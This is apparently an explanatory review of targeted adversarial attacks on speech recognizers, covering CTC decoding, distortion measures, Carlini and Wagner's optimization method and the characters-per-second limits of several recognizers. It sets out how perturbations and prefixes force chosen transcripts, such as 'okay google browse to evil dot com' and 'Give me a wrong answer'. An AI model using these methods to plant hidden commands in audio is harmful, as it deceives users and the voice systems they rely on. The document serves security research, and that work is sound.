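# Targeted transcription attacks on speech recognizers: how much text can be forced, and at what cost in distortion and computing time

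## How a recognizer turns audio into text, and how added noise is measured

A targeted transcription attack slightly alters an audio recording so that a speech recognizer transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. The altered recording still sounds much like the original to a human listener. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clip in which someone says "Play the Beatles" and the recognizer transcribes "Unlock the front door". Voice assistants act on such transcripts, which is one reason security researchers study the attack. They call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Most early work on these dealt with images, and *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) extended it to whole sentences of speech.

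The attacker wants the recognizer to output a chosen text, called the target. The attacker starts with an original recording, x, which may contain speech, music or other sound, and adds a second signal, the perturbation δ, so that the recognizer receives x + δ. How long the target can be and how loud δ must be depend considerably on how the recognizer works.

### From samples to characters

Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples. The recordings in these experiments have 16,000 samples per second, and each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767 because it is stored in 16 bits. Samples stay near zero during silence and swing further from zero in both directions as the sound gets louder. The perturbation is a list of the same length, and the attack adds the two lists sample by sample.

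A recognizer does not interpret samples one at a time. It cuts the recording into short slices called frames and works out how much energy each frame contains at different frequencies. DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recognizer and the one that Carlini and Wagner attacked, produces 50 frames per second, so a new frame starts every 20 milliseconds, or every 320 samples. A neural network then assigns a probability to each possible symbol in each frame. The symbols are the letters a to z, the space, and a special symbol called the blank, which stands for no character at all. (Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh on the original Deep Speech design list an apostrophe as well.)

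People speak at different speeds, and the transcripts used to train a recognizer don't show when each letter is spoken. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training method that doesn't need this timing. It allows any sequence with one symbol per frame, called an alignment, that produces the correct text once you merge adjacent repeated symbols and then remove the blanks (Hannun, 2017, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*).

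If six frames have the symbols "a a b blank blank b", merging repeats leaves "a b blank b", and dropping the blank then leaves "abb". Dropping the blanks first would put the two b's side by side, and merging would then leave "ab". A doubled letter therefore needs a blank between its two copies, and without one "hello" would come out as "helo".

Many alignments lead to the same text. Hannun counts around 10^40 for 100 frames and a 50-character text without doubled letters. The probability of an alignment is the product of its per-frame probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments. A dynamic-programming algorithm can compute this sum without listing the alignments. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the sum. Developers train the network to make this loss small for correct transcripts. An attacker can instead keep the network fixed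 and adjust δ until the loss is small for the target text.

The last step, decoding, turns the table of probabilities into one text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and applies the two rules to the result. Hannun notes that this works well in many applications but can miss a text whose probability is spread over several alignments. Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "blank blank", which has a probability of 0.36 and gives an empty transcript. But the text "a" has a total probability of 0.64, because three alignments produce it: "a a" (0.16), "a blank" (0.24) and "blank a" (0.24).

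Beam-search decoding would find the "a". It moves through the frames with a limited list of the best partial texts, scoring each by adding up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to it. It can also use a language model, a separate model of which word sequences are likely. DeepSpeech's *CTC beam search decoder*, a documentation page for a later version of the program, describes beam search with or without a language model. Carlini and Wagner tuned some of their recordings against greedy decoding alone. Beam search often transcribed these as text closer to the target than to the original words, but not as the target itself.

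CTC is still in use. *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation*, a 2025 paper from RWTH Aachen University, examines how to handle the blank when developers transfer the abilities of large speech models to smaller ones. Two other designs also matter for the attacks.

A hybrid recognizer, such as one built with the open-source toolkit Kaldi, uses a neural network to estimate which speech sounds, called phones, are present in each frame. The recognizer then searches a large graph, built from a pronunciation dictionary and a model of word order, for the most probable sequence of words.

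An attention decoder outputs the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a character or a piece of a word. It uses the whole recording to produce each token, and the tokens are not matched to fixed individual frames. The decoder stops when it produces a special end-of-text token.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

These are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the whole model, including every parameter. The attacker can therefore compute how a slight change to any audio sample would alter the probability of the target text, and an attack repeats this calculation many times. Carlini and Wagner also assumed that the finished file goes straight into the recognizer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018), which attacked Kaldi, made the same assumption. A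 loudspeaker, a room and a microphone would all distort the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when they were played aloud and recorded.

By their test, an attack succeeds only if the transcript matches the target exactly. This makes the success rate easy to interpret, but it does not measure near misses, since an attack that gets one letter wrong every time scores 0%. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) therefore also reports the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the transcript into the target.

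Researchers working on hybrid recognizers usually count errors in whole words. The word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference text, which in a targeted attack is the target. Eisenhofer and colleagues count an attack as successful only at a word error rate of 0%. The rate can exceed 100%. For their four-word target, "send secret financial report", an unrelated ten-word transcript would contain four substitutions and six insertions, giving a rate of 250%. Subtracting an average word error rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the success rate. An average of 36% might mean that a few attempts had very high error rates, or that most were wrong by one word.

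### Peak measures

Carlini and Wagner measure the perturbation by its single largest sample, relative to the largest sample of the original recording:

relative peak distortion = 20 · log10( max|δ| / max|x| )

Their printed formula omits the absolute-value bars, which are needed because samples can be negative. The result is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB correspond to a factor of ten in sample amplitude and 6 dB to a factor of about two. A perturbation is normally smaller than the recording, so the figure is negative, and a more negative figure means a quieter perturbation. The table converts three values from Carlini and Wagner's experiments into sample amplitudes, for a fairly loud recording and for a quiet one.

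| Relative peak distortion | Share of the recording's peak | Largest sample of δ if the peak is 10,000 | Largest sample of δ if the peak is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −18 dB | 12.6% | 1,259 | 126 |
| −31 dB | 2.8% | 282 | 28 |
| −45 dB | 0.56% | 56 | 6 |

Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. At the bottom right of the table, the perturbation is only a few whole-number steps, so rounding starts to matter.

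Some papers give a limit in sample values instead. *WaveGuard* (2021) lists earlier attacks with maximum changes of 100 and 400, and calls its own starting limit of 500 "fairly perceptible". These limits are hard to interpret without knowing how loud the recording is. A change of 400 is −28 dB relative to a peak of 10,000, but −14 dB relative to a peak of 2,000.

The relative version also has a weakness, because one sample determines the figure for the whole recording. If five seconds of soft speech peaks at 2,000 and the perturbation peaks at 564, the relative peak distortion is −11 dB, which is poor. If someone then bumps the microphone during the same recording, adding a one-millisecond click that reaches 20,000, the distortion falls to −31 dB, although the speech and the perturbation are unchanged and the perturbation is just as audible outside the click.

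### Signal-to-noise ratios

A signal-to-noise ratio takes every sample into account. The power P of a signal is the mean of its squared samples, and the plain ratio is

SNR = 10 · log10( P(x) / P(δ) )

Unlike with the peak measure, a higher plain ratio means quieter noise, and a negative one means that the perturbation carries more energy than the recording. The click still raises this ratio, by just under 3 dB if the soft speech has a typical sample size (the square root of its power) of 300, whereas it changes the peak measure by 20 dB.

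What the plain ratio misses is the difference between loud and quiet passages. Suppose that half of a recording is speech 30 dB above the noise, and the other half is a pause in which the room's hum is no stronger than the noise. Nearly all the energy lies in the speech, so the plain ratio comes out at 27 dB, although a listener may hear the noise plainly in the pause. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio deals with this by computing a ratio for each short segment and averaging the results in decibels:

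segmental SNR = (1/K) · Σ 10 · log10( energy of x in segment k / energy of δ in segment k )

K is the number of segments. Eisenhofer and colleagues use segments of 16 milliseconds, or 256 samples. The segmental ratio is 15 dB in the example with the pause. In the example with the click, the ratio rises by less than 0.1 dB because the click affects one of about 312 segments.

### Hearing thresholds and listeners

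None of these formulas accounts for human hearing. A hearing threshold is the level a sound must reach at a given frequency before a person can hear it. The threshold is higher for very low and very high tones. It also rises near a louder sound of similar frequency and briefly after a loud sound ends, an effect called masking that MP3 compression exploits. Schönherr and colleagues compute these thresholds from the original recording, for every frame and frequency, and use them to limit the perturbation during the attack. Their measure of audible noise, φ, adds up the decibels by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold and divides by the number of frame-and-frequency cells. Without the thresholds, their attack averaged 11.62 dB on this scale, which they describe as clearly perceptible.

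Keeping added noise close to the masking thresholds makes it harder to hear but does not guarantee that it is inaudible. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports a listening test on perturbations made stronger to withstand disturbance. Listeners told the clean recording from the altered one 97% of the time without masking thresholds and 89% of the time with them.

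*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) tested the peak measure with 18 listeners and found it a poor guide to audibility. Earlier papers had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable, and about nine in ten of the altered clips met that standard in every class of recording except silence. Each listener heard a clean clip and its altered version, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would give 50%. The listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. The noise was most noticeable in the gaps around the words. A demonstration page with the same title includes a clip at −35 dB by the peak measure and −8 dB by the paper's proposed measure for the background. The experiment used one-second commands and perturbations that had to work on many recordings at once, which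 takes more noise than an attack on a single recording. The results are therefore good evidence against the −32 dB rule, but weaker evidence about how audible a sentence-length attack is.

### Why the figures do not convert

Converting the peak measure into a plain signal-to-noise ratio requires knowing the shape of both signals. For example, if a recording has a peak of 10,000 and a typical sample magnitude of 1,000, a perturbation at −31 dB has a largest sample of 282. If every sample of the perturbation is plus or minus 282, the signal-to-noise ratio is 11 dB. If the perturbation reaches 282 only occasionally and has a typical magnitude of 50, the ratio is 26 dB. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites a recording-industry rule that noise must have a ratio of at least 20 dB to be imperceptible. Only the second perturbation meets that threshold, although the two are equal by the peak measure.

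Papers that report distortion in decibels do not all compute it the same way. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) also reports distortion as a negative number of decibels, but computes it from a ratio of sound intensities rather than from peaks.

The segmental ratio can mislead when used to compare different kinds of audio. Against an unmodified Kaldi, without masking, Eisenhofer and colleagues obtained an average ratio of about 23 dB for music and 12 dB for birdsong. They report that the absolute amount of added noise was similar, and attribute the gap to the wider swings of energy in music.

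## From similar-sounding targets to any sentence, 2016 to 2018

Before 2018, researchers could make a recognizer output a command of their choice, and they could slightly alter a recording to make its transcript wrong. Nobody had combined the two by slightly altering an existing recording so that it was transcribed as any chosen sentence.

### Commands that sound like noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) produced audio that people hear as noise but devices transcribe as commands. One version of their attack needed no knowledge of the recognizer's internals. It reduced a spoken command to the kind of acoustic features that recognizers use, then turned those features back into sound, which discarded much of what people rely on to understand speech. Phones running Google's recognizer accepted the garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials. People understood the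 garbled phrase 22% of the time, compared with 89% for the normal version, but they understood the garbled "call 911" 94% of the time.

The white-box version targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recognizer that used older statistical models instead of a neural network. It looked up the target's speech sounds in a dictionary and built the audio one frame at a time, without any recorded speech. For each frame, it chose the features that best matched the next speech sound and searched for samples that would produce them. Each frame had 410 samples and shared 250 of them with the frame before, so the search had 160 new samples to set. Natural speech takes about a dozen frames per speech sound, but Carlini and colleagues used about four where possible, because Sphinx recognizes such fast speech better than people do.

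The resulting audio for "okay google, take a picture" had 101 frames, or about one second. Sphinx recognized it in 82 of 100 trials when a loudspeaker played it half a metre from the microphone. People tried 377 times to transcribe the white-box commands and got the meaning right once. In another test, listeners heard one of these commands between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% tried to transcribe it.

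In 2016, attackers could already choose the text freely, but they could not hide it in a recording that sounded like something else. The white-box attack built its sound from scratch to produce the target text, so there was no original recording and no perturbation to measure. A person nearby would hear a burst of noise. Carlini and colleagues also noted that extracting features is much more complex for speech than for images, which made it harder to work back from the desired output to the audio samples.

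### Near misses with Houdini

A year later, in *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) did start from existing recordings. They attacked a CTC recognizer similar to DeepSpeech 2, a successor to Deep Speech. They were wary of using the CTC loss to guide the attack, because nobody had proved that lowering it reliably improves the measure of interest, such as the word error rate. The word error rate can't guide the attack directly either, because it changes only when a whole word changes and so doesn't indicate which way to nudge a sample.

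Their solution was to multiply the error rate by a factor that changes smoothly:

Houdini loss = P( γ > g(target) − g(output) ) · error(output, target)

Here g is the network's score for a text, and γ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output is the text with the highest score, so the difference g(target) − g(output) is never positive. The probability is close to 1 when the target's score is far below the output's, and falls to 0.5 as the target's score approaches the output's. An attacker can therefore compute how each sample affects the loss, even while the transcript stays the same.

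This worked well for causing errors of any kind. With the smallest perturbations tested, the Houdini loss produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell the altered recordings from the originals only 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forcing a particular text was harder. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the recognizer made mistakes, but its output didn't necessarily resemble the target. Similar-sounding targets worked better, though neither of the two printed examples matches its target. In one, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target was "a green thank saint frenzier". The recognizer produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a word error rate of 60%. In the other, the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", and the output was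 "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". Only "am right" matches, and the word error rate is 125%. Both attempts would fail the exact-match test that Carlini and Wagner later used.

Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" on speech recognizers than on vision systems. Carlini and Wagner quote this sentence without its ending, which names pose estimators and semantic segmentation systems as examples of vision systems. These were the two vision tasks in the *Houdini* experiments, and the attacks on them succeeded in ways that had no equivalent in speech. A slightly altered photo of a standing person made the pose estimation network report the pose of someone lying down. The segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a category, could be made to output the outline of a cartoon character for a street scene.

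### Optimizing the whole recording at once

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had both worked on *Hidden Voice Commands*, released *Audio Adversarial Examples* in January 2018 and revised it that March. They wanted the quietest perturbation δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly the target. An optimizer cannot use that requirement directly, because the transcript either matches or doesn't, and a failed attempt does not show how to improve. They therefore replaced the requirement with the CTC loss, which falls gradually as the target becomes more probable.

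To lower the loss, the attacker needs its gradient, which shows how much a tiny change in each sample would change the loss. Carlini and Wagner computed it by working backwards through the neural network and the feature extraction to the raw samples. The 2016 attack had fixed the audio one frame at a time, but the new one adjusted every sample at each step, so changes early in the clip could be based partly on their effect on later letters.

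The peak of the perturbation caused a further difficulty. The peak depends on one sample at a time, and an optimizer that tries to minimize it directly often oscillates around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner minimized a sum of two terms instead, and dealt with the peak separately by setting a cap τ:

minimize Σδᵢ² + c · CTC loss(x + δ, target), with relative peak distortion ≤ τ

The first term sums the squares of the perturbation's samples to keep its total energy low. The second pushes the transcript towards the target, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

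The cap starts high enough for the attack to succeed easily. Once the recognizer outputs the target, the attacker lowers the cap and continues from the perturbation already found. For example, if an attack succeeds with no sample of δ above 1,000, the next cap might be 800. This repeats until the optimizer can't find a solution, and the attacker keeps the quietest perturbation that worked. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 steps of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, but processing ten at once cut the time to a few minutes each.

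A CTC loss of zero would guarantee the right transcript, because the target would have a probability of 1, but the transcript can be right at a much higher loss. In an example that they plot, the recognizer outputs the target once the loss falls below 10, which corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. That can be enough because the rest of the probability is spread over a huge number of other texts. An optimizer that keeps lowering the loss after the transcript is right may add unnecessary noise.

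Carlini and Wagner did not report running the Houdini loss in their own procedure, so the two papers don't establish whether Cisse and colleagues had less success because of their loss or because of how they ran the optimization. The papers do show that the CTC loss was good enough. The talk slides for *Audio Adversarial Examples* present it as the "only necessary change" to the standard attack on images, apart from some tuning and practical details.

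### Why a single step fails

Thousands of steps may seem excessive, because attacks on image classifiers can work in one. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and then moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction lowers the loss:

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This works if the network is almost linear near the original image. The gradient at that image then remains a good guide for the whole distance, and many tiny changes add up to a large effect on the output.

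Carlini and Wagner tested whether this also holds for speech by plotting the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One line led to an adversarial example that the full attack had already found, and the other followed the single-step direction. At first, the loss fell faster in the single-step direction, as expected, because that direction comes from the gradient at the start. But it soon stopped falling and never got low enough for the target to appear. Along the other line, it kept falling until the transcript matched the target.

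The plot covers distances up to about 3,000, measured as the square root of the summed squares of δ. In a five-second recording, that is a typical change of about 11 units per sample, so the gradient becomes misleading even while the changes are small. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinear feature extraction and to the recurrent network, which passes information from frame to frame through many rounds of computation. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction when the old one stops helping.

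The plot shows only one recording, but they report that single-step attacks were ineffective for targeted transcription in general. A single step could still cause arbitrary errors, which is much easier because one wrong letter is enough. Random noise with the same distortion was five times less effective at causing such errors.

### The test on Common Voice

Carlini and Wagner tested the full attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences. They chose ten incorrect targets at random for each clip, giving 1,000 pairs. The attack produced the exact target every time, with a mean relative peak distortion of −31 dB. The project page for *Audio Adversarial Examples* includes a clip transcribed as "without the dataset the article is useless" and an altered version transcribed as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The attack in the 2016 paper used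 the same command, but had to deliver it in a burst of noise.

Carlini and Wagner chose targets at random, but only from those that were theoretically reachable. DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, so a one-second clip, with its 50 frames, can't produce 60 characters. This limit rules out few ordinary sentences. The "okay google" command has 34 characters and needs one blank to separate the double o, so it fits into 35 frames, or 0.7 seconds. Still, the claim of 100% success for any target applies only to targets that fit into the clip's frames. They also reached the maximum of 50 characters per second, but with louder perturbations.

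The 100% success rate means that the attack found a solution at some volume for every pair, since the cap on distortion could start as high as necessary. Some of these solutions were much louder than the mean. The 95% interval for distortion ran from −45 dB to −15 dB, so the perturbation's peak ranged from 0.56% to about 18% of the recording's peak.

Carlini and Wagner call this range a "95% confidence interval" in the first version of the paper and a "95% interval" in the published version. A confidence interval usually describes uncertainty about a mean, but this range almost certainly describes the spread of the individual examples. With 100 clips and 1,000 pairs, the uncertainty about the mean would be one or two decibels at most, not 15.

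Requiring an exact match increases the distortion, and Carlini and Wagner note that accepting small errors such as misspellings would lower it substantially. Using perturbations that only just work keeps the distortion low but makes the examples fragile. Adding random noise with a relative peak of −30 dB destroyed the target text but caused only minor changes in the transcripts of normal recordings. Making the examples withstand that noise increased the distortion by about 10 dB, roughly tripling the perturbation's peak amplitude. The sturdier examples also survived MP3 compression.

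Carlini and Wagner used a second pass with a different loss to make the perturbations quieter. If the target is "ABCD" and the recognizer already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. For the second pass, they fixed the alignment by taking the most probable symbol in each frame of the successful example from the first. The new loss measures how far the desired symbol's score in each frame falls below the highest score among the other symbols, and it drops to zero once the desired symbol leads. (The printed formula reverses the two terms, but the intention is clear from the text.) They also replaced the single constant c with a separate weight for each frame, because some characters are harder to force than others and a weight large enough for the hardest would be excessive for the rest. The second pass lowered the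 mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, or from 2.8% to 1.3% of the recording's peak. However, these examples are guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding, for which a narrow lead in every frame is enough.

The result applied to recognizers trained as a single neural network. Carlini and Wagner noted in their talk slides that nobody had yet produced such adversarial examples for speech systems based on traditional machine learning. Later in 2018, Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, which combines a neural network with a traditional search.

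### What "over 99.9% similar" means

The abstract of *Audio Adversarial Examples* describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original, but the paper doesn't explain how Carlini and Wagner calculated this. The figure probably comes from the mean distortion of −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the recording's peak. Squaring 2.8% gives 0.08%, which leaves a similarity of 99.92%. Without squaring, the similarity would be about 97%. Squaring is plausible because it is common in audio, where power is proportional to the square of amplitude, but this explanation is a guess.

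The Register's *Audio tweaked just 0.1% to fool speech recognition engines* (2018) took the figure to mean that the attack changes the waveform by 0.1%. In peak amplitude, a 0.1% change would be −60 dB, which is 15 dB quieter than the quiet end of the reported interval and 29 dB quieter than the mean.

The squared figure compares only the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording, so it doesn't give the perturbation's share of the energy either. In the earlier example, the perturbation was at −31 dB, its samples were all plus or minus 282, and the signal-to-noise ratio was 11 dB. That perturbation has about 8% of the recording's power, a hundred times the squared peak ratio of 0.08%.

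A percentage of this kind is also a poor measure of whether people can hear the change. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* said that anyone would notice the noise after the first pass, and that the second makes it too quiet to hear. Carlini and Wagner's paper reports no listening test to support either claim. They call the perturbation "nearly inaudible" in the paper, but on the project page they say a close listener can hear a subtle difference between the two "okay google" clips.

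## How many characters fit into a second of audio

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 per second of audio. The recognizer's design sets this limit, so a louder perturbation doesn't raise it. Carlini and Wagner reached the limit in 2018, at a mean relative peak distortion of −18 dB.

The mean of −18 dB at the full rate is best compared with the −38 dB that Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged on ordinary targets after the second pass, because at the full rate they could use that pass's loss function from the start. The peak amplitude of the distortion is ten times higher at −18 dB than at −38 dB. They give only the mean for the full-rate test, so it is unclear how much the distortion varied between recordings.

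### No spare frames

Suppose a one-second clip has 50 frames and the target has 50 characters, with no doubled letters. Merging repeats and dropping blanks can only shorten a sequence, so 50 symbols can produce 50 characters only if neither step removes anything. The first frame must have the first character, the second frame the second character, and so on. Because only one alignment is possible, Carlini and Wagner didn't need a first pass to find one.

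Slightly shorter targets have far more alignments. For a target of L characters without doubled letters, in a recording of T frames, the number of alignments is

C(T + L, 2L)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In 50 frames, a target of 49 characters has 99 alignments, because the spare frame can repeat any of the 49 characters or put a blank in any of 50 positions. A target of 45 characters has about 58 million alignments, and one of 25 characters has about 5 × 10^19.

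With spare frames, the optimizer can place a letter where the recording already has a similar sound, or cover an unhelpful sound with blanks. At the full rate it can do neither, because each frame needs its own letter, even though a natural speech sound lasts about 120 milliseconds, or six DeepSpeech frames. This probably explains much of the extra noise, but Carlini and Wagner didn't test this.

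A target with doubled letters can't reach 50 characters per second, because each doubled letter needs a blank between its two copies:

frames needed = characters + doubled letters

A 50-character sentence with one doubled letter needs 51 frames, or 1.02 seconds. Repeated letters add little time to English sentences but can add much more to other strings. A one-second clip has room for only 25 copies of the same letter in a row.

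### Dickens in a ten-word sentence

The talk slides for *Audio Adversarial Examples* include a recording that DeepSpeech transcribes as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", which is 50 characters including spaces. After the attack, DeepSpeech transcribes the recording as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "It was the best of times" through "the epoch of incredulity".

Without punctuation, the target has 164 characters. Its two doubled letters, both in "foolishness", each need an extra frame, which brings the total to 166 frames, or 3.32 seconds. The slides don't give the length of the recording. At 150 words per minute, a common pace for English, the ten spoken words would take four seconds, or 200 frames, and the target would use 83% of them. A three-second recording would have only 150 frames, so the target would have to stop just before the last "epoch". Reading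 the whole target aloud at 150 words per minute would take more than 14 seconds.

### The limit in bits

The limit on characters also limits how much information the attacker can put into the transcript. DeepSpeech has 27 symbols apart from the blank. At the full rate, each character must differ from the one before it, which leaves 26 choices. Each character therefore carries log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits, and 50 characters per second carry about 235 bits per second. Including targets that are shorter or have doubled letters adds only about 0.1 bits per second. If the recognizer also has an apostrophe, the limit is about 238 bits per second.

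Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, estimated that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second on average. The limit of 235 bits per second is six times as high, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The limit counts every possible string of letters, most of which are gibberish, while the estimate for speech accounts for some syllables being more likely than others to follow a given syllable.

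English spoken at 150 words per minute comes to about 15 characters per second, assuming an average of six characters per word, including the space. For ordinary sentences, then, the limit is a little over three times the rate of speech. The white-box attack of 2016 had already exceeded the normal rate of speech with the command "okay google, take a picture", which put 26 characters into about one second of noise.

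### A misunderstanding about speed

The figure of 50 characters per second refers to seconds of audio, but some early readers took it to be the speed of the attack's computation. The Register wrote that the attack was not yet real-time because the system only worked at around 50 characters per second. The wording of the first abstract may have caused the confusion. As quoted in The Next Web's *AI learns how to fool speech-to-text. That's bad news for voice assistants* (2018), the audio transcribes as any phrase "at a rate of up to 50 characters per second". The later abstract has "per second of audio", and Discover's *You hear one thing, but the computer hears another* explained the figure correctly.

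The Register was right that the attack didn't run in real time. Computing one example could take about an hour, which is one character every 22 seconds for a target as long as the Dickens passage. If 50 characters per second were the computing speed, the attack would easily keep up with a person speaking at 15.

### Recognizers with other frames and symbols

The same calculation works for any CTC recognizer, but later designs have different frame spacings and output different units. The wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, which Facebook's researchers introduced in 2020, also starts a new frame every 20 milliseconds and usually outputs characters. Its limit is therefore almost the same as DeepSpeech's. (A one-second clip gives 49 frames instead of 50, because the last frame needs slightly more audio than remains.)

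Conformer, a 2020 Google design, combines four 10-millisecond slices into one 40-millisecond frame. FastConformer, a 2023 NVIDIA version, combines eight, so a new frame starts every 80 milliseconds. Developers often train these models to output word pieces, which can be single letters, common letter groups or whole short words. With CTC, Conformer can output at most 25 word pieces per second, and FastConformer at most 12.5.

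The number of characters this allows depends on the target text. In the Dickens passage, "it", "was", "the" and "of" are common enough to be single pieces, and they account for 24 of the 36 words. If the other 12 words take three pieces each on average, the passage has 60 pieces. It would then fit into 2.4 seconds with Conformer and 4.8 seconds with FastConformer, compared with 3.32 seconds for DeepSpeech. Far fewer characters of a random string would fit in the same time, because each letter might need its own piece. On FastConformer, that would limit the attacker to 12.5 characters per second.

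Word pieces also change the exception for doubled letters. CTC merges repeated pieces, not repeated letters inside a piece, so "foolishness" may need no extra frame. CTC needs a blank only when the same piece occurs twice in a row, as it might in "had had".

Each piece from a vocabulary of 1,024 word pieces carries about 10 bits, which gives limits of about 250 bits per second with 40-millisecond frames and 125 with 80-millisecond frames. Longer frames save computing time and, as a side effect, reduce how much text an attacker can force into each second of audio.

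A transducer also moves through the recording frame by frame, but it can output several symbols before moving on. In the standard design, the blank means "go to the next frame", and the recognizer doesn't merge repeated symbols, so doubled letters need no separator. The audio sets no fixed limit on the number of symbols, so programs usually impose one to prevent endless output. With a limit of ten per frame, a FastConformer transducer could in principle output 125 word pieces per second.

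| Recognizer | New frame every | Output unit | Most units per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 20 ms | character | 50 |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 20 ms | character | 50 |
| Conformer with CTC | 40 ms | word piece | 25 |
| FastConformer with CTC | 80 ms | word piece | 12.5 |
| FastConformer transducer | 80 ms | word piece | 125, if the program allows ten per frame |

These are limits on what the recognizers can output. An attacker may not be able to reach them with a quiet perturbation, or at all.

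### Forty-four characters per second on wav2vec 2.0

A recent experiment comes close to the limit for wav2vec 2.0, although it had a different purpose. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) played a short sound before the speech instead of adding a perturbation to it. They computed one prefix for each recognizer and tested it in front of many recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They wanted the transcript to begin with "Give me a wrong answer" and continue with the speaker's actual words. They counted an attempt as successful if the transcript began with the phrase.

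The phrase has 22 characters and no doubled letters, so a CTC recognizer with 20-millisecond frames needs at least 0.44 seconds to output it. Liu and colleagues tried prefixes of several lengths, each with a peak amplitude of at most 2% of the largest value the file can hold.

| Length of prefix | Characters per second of prefix | wav2vec 2.0, base | wav2vec 2.0, large | Whisper, base | Whisper, large-v3-turbo |
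|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 22 | 94.15% | 99.93% | 98.70% | 93.09% |
| 0.75 s | 29 | 92.37% | 99.37% | 92.79% | 59.31% |
| 0.5 s | 44 | 7.61% | 89.58% | 45.46% | 8.27% |
| 0.25 s | 88 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.24% | 0.00% |

With a half-second prefix, the larger wav2vec model still produced the phrase in about nine out of ten attempts. At that length, the phrase takes up 44 characters per second of prefix, or 88% of the limit. A quarter-second prefix covers only about 12 frames, and neither wav2vec model ever produced the phrase.

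The frame limit predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the limit's effect. The wav2vec network uses the whole recording to process each frame, so a prefix can affect frames after its own end, and some letters may have been transcribed from the short pause before the speech. Most attempts on the smaller model also failed at half a second, when there were still enough frames for the phrase, so an attack can evidently become too difficult before the frames run out.

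The result isn't directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's −18 dB. The prefix had no speech underneath it to override, which should make the task easier. But the same prefix had to work in front of recordings it wasn't computed for and leave the rest of the transcript intact. Relative peak distortion doesn't apply either, because the prefix is a separate sound.

### Whisper's limit is per window

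Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an attention decoder. It processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. The decoder has 448 token positions. By default, OpenAI's program allows up to 224 new tokens per window and leaves the rest for earlier text and control symbols.

The limit of 224 tokens for a full window works out to about 7.5 tokens per second. English tokens average roughly four characters, so the limit is about 30 characters per second, which is less than DeepSpeech allows. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 text tokens, this is equivalent to about 117 bits per second.

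But the limit applies to the whole window, however little of it contains recorded sound, so a one-second clip can also produce 224 tokens, or around 900 characters. The Dickens passage would need only a few dozen tokens, so the limit would allow it even in a half-second clip. Short recordings may still contain too little audio to steer the decoder through a long text.

The Whisper results in *GhostPrefix* suggest that this is hard. On the large-v3-turbo model, the success rate for "Give me a wrong answer" fell from 93.09% with a one-second prefix to 8.27% with half a second. The token limit can't explain the drop, because the phrase uses only a tiny part of the allowance. A louder prefix, or one computed for a single recording, might do better.

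Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper with perturbations computed separately for each recording. They tested nine versions of the model, with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, on 17 LibriSpeech recordings. The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com", which has 29 characters. They lowered the cap on the perturbation after each success, as Carlini and Wagner had done.

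The unmodified attack worked poorly on Whisper. Olivier and Raj found that the first token was especially hard to force, so they gave it twice the weight of each later token in the loss. An attention decoder chooses each token based partly on its earlier output, so the later tokens of a plausible sentence may become easier to force once the decoder has produced the beginning.

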